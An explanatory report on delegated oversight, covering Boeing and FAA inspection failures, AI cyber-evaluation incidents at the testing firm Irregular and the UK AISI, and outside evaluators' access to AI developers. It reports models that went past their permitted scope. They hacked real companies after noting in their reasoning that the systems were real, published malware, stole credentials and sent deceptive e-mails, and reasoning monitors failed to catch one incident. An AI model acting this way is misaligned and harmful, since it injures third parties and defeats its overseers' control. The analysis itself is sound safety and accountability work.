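Boeing has since revised the procedure, and only staff with extra training can now start a removal in its system. New door workers must watch each task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. Boeing and Spirit have also designed a change to the plug, with cords that leave any removed bolts hanging visibly and catches that block the wall panels until someone engages the catches. This is probably the strongest change, because it works even if everyone forgets the paperwork. It was still awaiting certification in May 2025.

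### What the FAA's audits missed

The FAA also had the information it needed. From October 2022 to September 2023, its inspectors conducted 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged breaches. Of these, 33 concerned manufacturing process control and 10 concerned document control. None specifically mentioned the removal procedure, although FAA inspectors told the NTSB that they knew of its history and the agency had approved each of Boeing's fixes.

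Several features of the FAA's system help explain the gap. Its software ranked factories by risk, using factors such as production volume and the number of suppliers. Boeing's plants would always rank in the highest category, which justified many audits but didn't help inspectors decide where to look inside the plant. None of the inspectors interviewed knew how the software identified areas of risk. The agency also normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case, so a ten-year-old problem could look only five years old.

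The NTSB named this weak oversight as a contributing factor. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. A yearly count of cases by procedure would have been enough to show the problem, since 16 cases concerned the removal procedure alone. The problem is easier to see in hindsight, though, because that procedure was one of many at a very large manufacturer.

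After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors into the Boeing and Spirit plants and audited the 737 line. It found breaches in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. The agency also stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, with a limit set in January 2024 of 38 aircraft a month, according to CAPA - Centre for Aviation's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025). A cap like this reduces the incentive to rush or skip inspections, though it doesn't directly improve them.

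The NTSB asked the FAA to track recurring problems by manufacturing process and to keep its old records. The Transportation Department's inspector general had found similar weaknesses in October 2024, and the FAA set target dates as late as March 2028 for fixing them.

### Surveillance that did not follow the risk

An overseer can carry out every scheduled inspection and still look in the wrong places. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Joint Polar Satellite System* (2020) gives an example from a contract for an infrared instrument on a weather satellite. NOAA paid for the instrument and NASA managed the contract.

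Subcontractors and suppliers accounted for about half the contract's value. From 2014, some could no longer reproduce earlier designs, and others damaged or contaminated components. The government had the right to audit any of them at random, at any level of the supply chain, and its plan called for preventing problems instead of detecting them later. It performed its mandatory inspections but mostly reacted to faults after they appeared. The auditors also couldn't find documentation for all the scheduled routine audits.

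The clearest lapse was that nobody in the programme reviewed the prime contractor's plan for buying special material, having it machined, and distributing the parts to subcontractors. Officials had listed the plan as a risk in 2014, and reviewers had asked the contractor for a copy in March 2015. Staff told the auditors that the contractor was responsible for the plan and that the contract didn't require the contractor to deliver it. Parts then arrived late, which the contractor's own staff called one of the biggest causes of extra cost and delay.

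The instrument ran $64.6 million over budget and 21 months late. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General didn't attribute this to surveillance alone, since suppliers had already lost some of their expertise because of a funding gap. Still, reading one plan would have taken little effort. The officials were right that the plan was the contractor's job, but they should still have read it. A duty holder with limited staff should shift them to risks it has already recorded, even if that means fewer routine inspections of suppliers with a good record.

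### Taking a delegation back

Oversight achieves little if the duty holder can't act on the results. Before work starts, the duty holder should decide what would make it withdraw the delegation and who would do the inspections instead. Without a replacement, withdrawal would stop production, so a threat to withdraw would not be credible.

An inspector who honestly misses a defect may need training and more frequent back-checks. But a proven false sign-off casts doubt on everything else the inspector has signed, so the duty holder should suspend the inspector at once and re-inspect their recent work, starting with anything that later operations will soon cover. If the inspection firm knew about the falsification or obstructs the back-checks, the duty holder should take back the whole job.

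The FAA has withdrawn part of the authority it delegated to Boeing. It took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a finished airplane is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes and for the 787 in 2022 over production defects. Boeing's delegates kept their other functions.

Withdrawing the company's authority to certify the MAX did not prevent the door plug accident. The 737-9 is a version of the MAX, so in 2023 the FAA itself was responsible for certifying the Alaska Airlines airplane. By the time of certification, wall panels had been hiding the empty bolt holes for weeks, so replacing the company's inspector with the government's made little difference because neither could see the fault.

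### Giving it back

Before restoring a delegation, the duty holder should have evidence that the problem is gone, and should decide in advance how much evidence is enough. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, describes an earlier attempt to return certification to Boeing, in August 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA officials had used no objective criteria and had relied on three inspections for the 787. If that account is right, the evidence was very weak. Even if 5% of airplanes had a serious fault, three inspections would have only a 14% chance of finding a faulty one.

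The next attempt was more careful. Starting on 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes from 20 July. The FAA said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

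Alternating weeks is a sensible design because both sides inspected airplanes from the same factories over the same months. A much lower rate of findings in Boeing's weeks would have suggested that its delegates were more lenient. But the announcement gave no figures, and "comparable" could cover a wide range. Boeing's delegates also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may be less strict when no one is comparing them.

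The comparison also can't detect shared errors. Each airplane had one certifier, so if Boeing and the FAA both missed the same kind of fault, their findings would match. If both inspected the same random sample of airplanes without seeing each other's results, the results would show how often one catches what the other misses. They still wouldn't reveal faults that neither can see at the end of the production line.

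The FAA's argument for returning the certificates partly addresses this. The agency says its inspectors will now spend more time earlier in the manufacturing process, where they can find problems sooner. To find the problem in the Alaska Airlines case, an inspector would have had to look at the plug after somebody closed it on the evening of 19 September and before the wall panels were installed, which was done by the next day.

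## What went wrong when AI developers used an outside firm for cyber tests

In 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. The developers had delegated these tests to learn how well their models could hack before releasing them. Irregular built simulated networks for the models to attack. Those networks should have had no connection to the internet, but some did, and apparently nobody noticed for months.

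Irregular is a security company based in Tel Aviv. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* that it had 50 employees.

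### Why the safeguards were off

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which are common in computer security. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a machine in an invented network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it, without specifying how.

Developers normally monitor a released model for misuse and use filters to block requests for help with hacking. They switch off both safeguards for capability tests because a filter that blocked an attack halfway through would hide what the model could have done. A developer that tested only the filtered model might badly underestimate the danger from an attacker who found a way around the filter. The models in Anthropic's tests still had their safety training, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

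Switching off the safeguards for testing is reasonable, but it works like a waiver, with isolation from the internet as the substitute check. Anthropic acknowledged that such testing is safe only if the environment properly contains the model. It also said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents. With those safeguards off, safety depended mostly on a network that Irregular had set up.

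### What each side believed about the internet

Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The models did have access, which Anthropic blamed on "a misunderstanding" with Irregular. In the same post, it called the open connection a misconfiguration that neither company had known about.

A misunderstanding would mean the two companies had different ideas of how the test should work, whereas with a misconfiguration they may have agreed on isolation but someone set up the network wrongly.

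Irregular's explanations point to both misunderstanding and human error. In its August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and promised to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*.

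Neither company's account includes the written specification for the tests, if there was one, so outsiders can't tell which fault came first. Simply trying to reach a public website from inside the test environment before starting the model would have caught both faults.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems. The earliest was in April.

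In one incident, Irregular had invented a company for the model Claude Opus 4.7 to attack, but the name matched a real company's web address. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

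In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not set out to attack the company.

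The third incident involved a research model that Anthropic used only internally. When it couldn't reach its simulated target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real and not part of the exercise.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it had reached only two of the three when it published its account on 30 July. Neither had detected the intrusion.

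The press had trouble at first describing what happened. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape", since the connection was already open.

### A fourth incident and a different explanation

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs and moved the date of the earliest known incident back by three months.

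The first review had missed this case because it relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. METR had not yet reported any findings.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside its cyber tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

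The result is fairly reassuring because the search covered far more than the first one and found all the known cases again. But Anthropic was still using its own model to review its own models. It also tested separate monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

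The change followed experiments in which researchers re-ran models from points in the original records and edited the evidence the models saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued attacking in most of the re-runs, so Anthropic thought the good outcome may have been luck.

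In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how well these rates would apply to real conditions, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

These findings make it harder to attribute the incidents entirely to the network. Irregular ran the environment, but Anthropic trained the models and chose to test them without safeguards. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Even if that is correct, a developer that fixed only the network would be relying on the next one to be isolated without flaws.

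### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 4 August and attributed it to a misconfiguration of Irregular's environment. In one test, a model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

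Meta followed on 6 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside service that Meta did not name. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta, like the other two developers, pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Google called the break-ins inadvertent, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Globes reported that Google, too, had pointed to Irregular, and that its models had stopped attacking once they identified the website as real.

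Irregular maintains that all four developers' cases were one issue, which is accurate if the issue is the open internet connection. But in August it also wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", meaning the one with the unlucky company name. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and only one depended on the name. If Anthropic is right, replacing that scenario would have left the main fault in place.

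The order of the announcements also raises a question about Irregular's openness. The firm says it told the relevant developers in late July. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm would not say whether any other clients had experienced the problem. In the summary of its August account, Irregular says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it says only that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Google did not make its case public until weeks later.

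A testing firm can have good reasons to let its customers speak first, such as a confidentiality agreement. But for about seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the public had incomplete information about how far the fault had spread, and the firm that knew the most declined to supply the rest.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's staff had looked for real companies with the invented name, but they missed a little-known website. The model's instructions included the simulated target's name and its address inside the test network. The model attacked that target as intended in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted the real website.

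Irregular stressed that it had never instructed models to attack anything outside the simulation. But according to Anthropic, none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Even without those limits, a participant acting in good faith might have wondered whether a real company was part of the exercise. Still, a sentence forbidding attacks on other systems would have removed one excuse for attacking it.

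The tests also ran on tight schedules. Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. That leaves little time to investigate an odd result and supports Lahav's remark about time pressure. The developers presumably had some control over these deadlines, since they were the customers and decided when to release their models.

Irregular also argues that testers sometimes need to give models controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a sealed simulation can't show everything they might do. This is a serious argument about how to design future tests, but it doesn't excuse the earlier tests, in which the developers believed their models had no internet access and told them so. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

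Lahav said in November that the fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day, but Irregular has published little about it. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted the lack of detail in August, and Bloomberg was still reporting few technical details three months later. Without those details, another testing firm can't easily check whether it has the same fault.

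### Two cases with different causes

OpenAI says the Irregular case is separate from its breach of Hugging Face, but press reports have sometimes merged the two. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) lists the Hugging Face attack among the breaches and names Irregular's open connection as the common factor. That attack began in OpenAI's own test environment, and the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out. OpenAI (2026) was investigating what the models had done inside its own network as well as at Hugging Face.

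The difference matters for accountability. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was responsible for both the model and the barrier that failed. In the Irregular cases, an outside firm ran the barrier, which was open from the start.

The other case took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In tests that began on 25 July, the institute deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating fake identities and sending deceptive e-mails to real people, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of 43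 runs.

The institute's instructions listed the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several that were off limits. But the institute had not explained what the models could use the internet for, and it thought this omission might have contributed to the problem.

The institute found the problem much faster than Irregular and its customers did. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began. OpenAI reports that the institute then stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

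### Who was accountable at each step

Four tasks could have prevented the Irregular incidents or limited the harm. For Anthropic's seven runs, the public accounts give the following picture.

| Task | Who was in a position to do it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the network | Irregular, which ran it, and Anthropic, which relied on it | Neither found the open connection before the runs |
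| Watch the logs | Both companies | Neither noticed until Anthropic's review in July |
| Stop a run | Anyone watching it live | No person appears to have stopped one, and one model stopped itself |
| Tell the victims | Both companies, once they knew | Anthropic told those it could reach on 27 July, and the fourth incident's victims later |

Irregular was best placed to verify the network because its staff built and controlled it. But Anthropic was the duty holder for its models' safety, and it had apparently not confirmed what it had told them about the network. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet in such tests was a matter of "basic control measures".

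Anthropic accepted that both companies could have validated the network, monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It has since set requirements for outside firms that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

That is the right attitude for a duty holder and close to the nuclear rule on delegation, but it is a statement about repairs. Anthropic presented it as part of a "blameless" review, a common practice in software companies in which staff study a failure without looking for someone to punish. Anthropic could still have identified which company was supposed to test the connection, but its account does not include this. An organisation can't tell whether it exercised its responsibility if it never establishes who had which job.

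Watching the logs is difficult. Irregular points out that a cyber test is full of behaviour that looks like an attack, so ordinary security software constantly raises alarms. It also says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Such cases would be hard to find by sampling. In Anthropic's figures, they made up six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. By the formula for back-checks, someone reading runs at random would need to read about 70,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

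But finding the fault did not require finding the rare attack. If an environment is supposed to be sealed, any successful connection to the outside is a warning, whatever the model does with it. An alarm for outgoing connections would therefore have worked without any way to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The UK institute had the harder job because it allowed some internet traffic, and its monitoring still detected something unusual within days.

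Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live could have intervened long before the end, provided that both companies had agreed who could halt a test. One of the few safeguards that worked came from outside both companies, when PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package.

Anthropic took three days to contact Irregular and the victims after it identified the incidents. The delay before that was longer, so the organisation attacked in January could not have heard about the attack until August at the earliest. OpenAI stated that affected third parties had been notified but did not specify who notified them. Irregular used similar wording in its August account.

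Notifying victims is more complicated when several developers share an environment. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real domain, so one organisation may have been attacked by several developers' models and received separate, partial explanations. Only Irregular could compile the full list of attacks.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer when Martin asked whether any affected organisation was considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them.

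### The question about the network logs

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and repeated a question that he said it had not addressed. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

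Casar asked again because OpenAI had acknowledged, in its report on the Hugging Face attack, that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May but that nobody escalated the matter. He wanted to know whether something similar had happened in the Irregular tests.

Anthropic's July post says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration before the review, and that both could have examined "evaluation transcripts or network logs" more thoroughly, which suggests that some logs existed. Each company may have been unaware of the fault either because its log reviewer missed it or because it never appointed a reviewer. Neither the post nor Irregular's August account names a person or team with that job.

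The remedy depends on why the traffic went unnoticed. If a reviewer missed it, reviewers may need better tools or more time, as Irregular suggests. If each company assumed that the other was reading the logs, better tools would not have helped. This can easily happen even when a written code assigns the task, as it did with the boiler inspectors who did not think checking a vessel's dimensions was their job.

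Casar also doubted that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents, because its review began only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic deserves credit for investigating then and for publishing what it found, but the dates support Casar's doubt, since the company had run the tests for months without finding the open connection.

Anthropic answered some of Casar's other questions a week later, in its September assessment. He had asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth. It also described the re-run experiments and released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders could check at least one case. Casar had asked for full responses to his August questions by 15 September.

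### METR's investigation

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said that METR would investigate all four incidents and have as much time as it considered necessary.

METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early November 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covered how the company uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

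Until METR reports its findings, most of what the public knows about the causes comes from the companies involved. A developer benefits if people blame a supplier's mistake rather than a dangerous model, while Irregular benefits if people think it made a small error and quickly fixed it. Anthropic's September assessment is more credible because it made the company's own models look worse than its July account had.

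METR could settle several points by comparing what Anthropic requested with what Irregular built, and by finding out who could see the network traffic at the time. It would need Irregular's records as well as Anthropic's to do this fully, but the published terms mention access only to Anthropic's.

### One firm serving four developers

A firm that tests models for several developers gains experience that no single developer would have, and it can pass on a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different firm with a similar fault, the other three might have taken longer to find it.

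The disadvantage of sharing a tester is that one mistake can affect every developer at once. All four developers had hired Irregular, so their precautions were not independent, and a fault in its environments weakened all of them. A shared fault could distort test results as well as containment. If a shared test made every model look worse at hacking than it was, all the developers might underestimate the danger, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

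The developers could still have provided some independence by checking Irregular's work themselves. If each had a 50% chance of testing the connection before its runs, regardless of what the others did, the chance that all four would skip the test would be only about 6%. But their decisions probably weren't independent, because each had the same reason to trust a specialist firm that the others also trusted.

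The Next Web argues that this concentration is the main risk, and that regulators should set security standards for testing firms. The article's mistake about Hugging Face doesn't affect that argument. But spreading the work among more firms wouldn't necessarily make each test safer. The UK institute is a separate, well-resourced evaluator, and models went beyond their limits in its tests too. More firms would mainly reduce the chance that everyone's tests fail in the same way at the same time.

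Developers may also find it hard to move work away from Irregular. Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. The developers may have decided that a firm that had just learned this lesson was safer than one that hadn't. They may also have had few alternatives with the same skills, in which case threatening to leave would give them little influence over how carefully Irregular works. A developer's staff could test the connection themselves in a few minutes per environment, without replacing the firm.

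## What outside evaluators of AI may see and publish

Irregular ran tests on the developers' behalf. Other outside evaluators examine the developers' own safety work, for example by judging whether a risk report supports its conclusion or whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The developer decides what these evaluators see and usually has a say in what they publish. In 2026 these terms varied widely, even across agreements between the same evaluator and company.

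Much of the public evidence about such terms comes from METR, the nonprofit that is also investigating the incidents in Irregular's tests. METR often publishes a note on access and redactions with its reviews, which makes its agreements easier to compare than most.

### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Developers chose the evaluators in all the arrangements described here. Polluting plants in Gujarat obtained lenient audits partly because they chose their auditors, and experts raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent of the developer, so they may not, for instance, own its shares or receive funding from it.

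METR meets the condition on funding because it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors pay for the work, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclosing in its reports any conflict it can't remove.

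A developer therefore can't reward METR with a higher fee, but it can decline to invite METR back. Developers also give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, which METR uses for its own research as well as for evaluations. In 2025, METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement, but this is possible only for models that anyone can obtain. METR can't study an unreleased model or a company's internal monitoring without the company's consent.

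### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports, which set out why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR published its first review of one in October 2025. For that review, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this version contained five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

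METR's next review, in May 2026, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development in some field, with catastrophic results. Anthropic had concluded in its report that this risk was very low. METR agreed but found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

Anthropic had drawn partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions needed different framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found a more important gap in Anthropic's argument, which did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

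METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The evaluations are the better evidence, since a company that had automated a field might not disclose it.

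This kind of verdict is useful because it separates whether a product is safe from whether its maker has shown that it is. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the report would have had to leave out one of these findings.

In both March and May, METR also wrote a second review that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised another if the published text differed in a way that affected its opinion. This procedure can establish whether Anthropic corrected the report, but finding out whether Anthropic ran a better survey the next time would take a new review.

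Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less generous terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text, but used neither right. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions.

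A veto affects what readers can infer even when the company doesn't use it. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the two harshest, the public would see eight, each with a truthful statement that the developer had removed nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic blocked a METR review, and METR disclosed the veto, which at least let readers take it into account.

The restriction to a single document is probably a greater weakness. A careful reader can find a bad inference or a miscounted answer in a report, but usually not a test that the report leaves out. The test engineer at N-Prime had the same problem when he checked a cart by reading its old paperwork. Unlike him, Jurkovic and colleagues told their readers what they had relied on.

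### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR had much closer access at OpenAI that summer, alongside Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the company's premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

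The evaluators saw more than Jurkovic and colleagues did but could publish less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions on their own, so a reader can't tell how much the summary omits or whether the omissions matter.

They had accepted these limits in advance. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. Limiting disclosure is reasonable in a security test, since a published list of gaps could help an attacker, or a model that had read it, avoid detection. But this doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't mention that something had been redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations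 to be more transparent.

The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the exercise, while the evaluators assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July. To verify the patches, they would have needed to return and test a system that had changed in other ways too.

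The repairs may well be sound, but only the company that made them has said so, as was true at first of the rivets on the Alaska Airlines airplane.

An earlier METR pilot gave companies less say over what was published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the use of non-public evidence. METR could also state that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement would have made the OpenAI summary easier to interpret without revealing any secrets.

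### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a standing system for outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed the month before that AI companies let such evaluators work inside them. NDTV describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow investigation requires | Only what Anthropic approves |
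| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in tier 2 |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This could matter as much as the laptops, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for.

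Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can still demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

The limits on METR's access are less clear. According to NDTV, METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). UA.News instead lists these three things as examples of what Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, it can still take the architecture into account in its conclusions.

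SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was in the first tier. It had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and was now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Tight control is partly justified in this field, because a review that explains exactly how a safeguard against biological weapons fails could help someone build such a weapon. But a right to redact would have been enough to protect the dangerous details, and a veto also let Anthropic block the verdict. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

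Anthropic was also working on an agreement with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work would include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. Unlike METR and SecureBio, Faculty is a business. If it charges Anthropic for the work and hopes for more, it will have an incentive to please Anthropic that METR, which is funded by donors, does not have. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as being at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights.

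### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR published its most ambitious study of a single developer on 5 November 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Anthropic announced its tiers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study as separate from the new programme.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also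 with a lot of uncertainty.

Readers could check little of the evidence behind METR's report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence and that the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal.

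METR reported that it had seen no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It also said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. That uncertainty makes the reasoning worth checking, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Other experts therefore cannot check how METR reached its conclusion.

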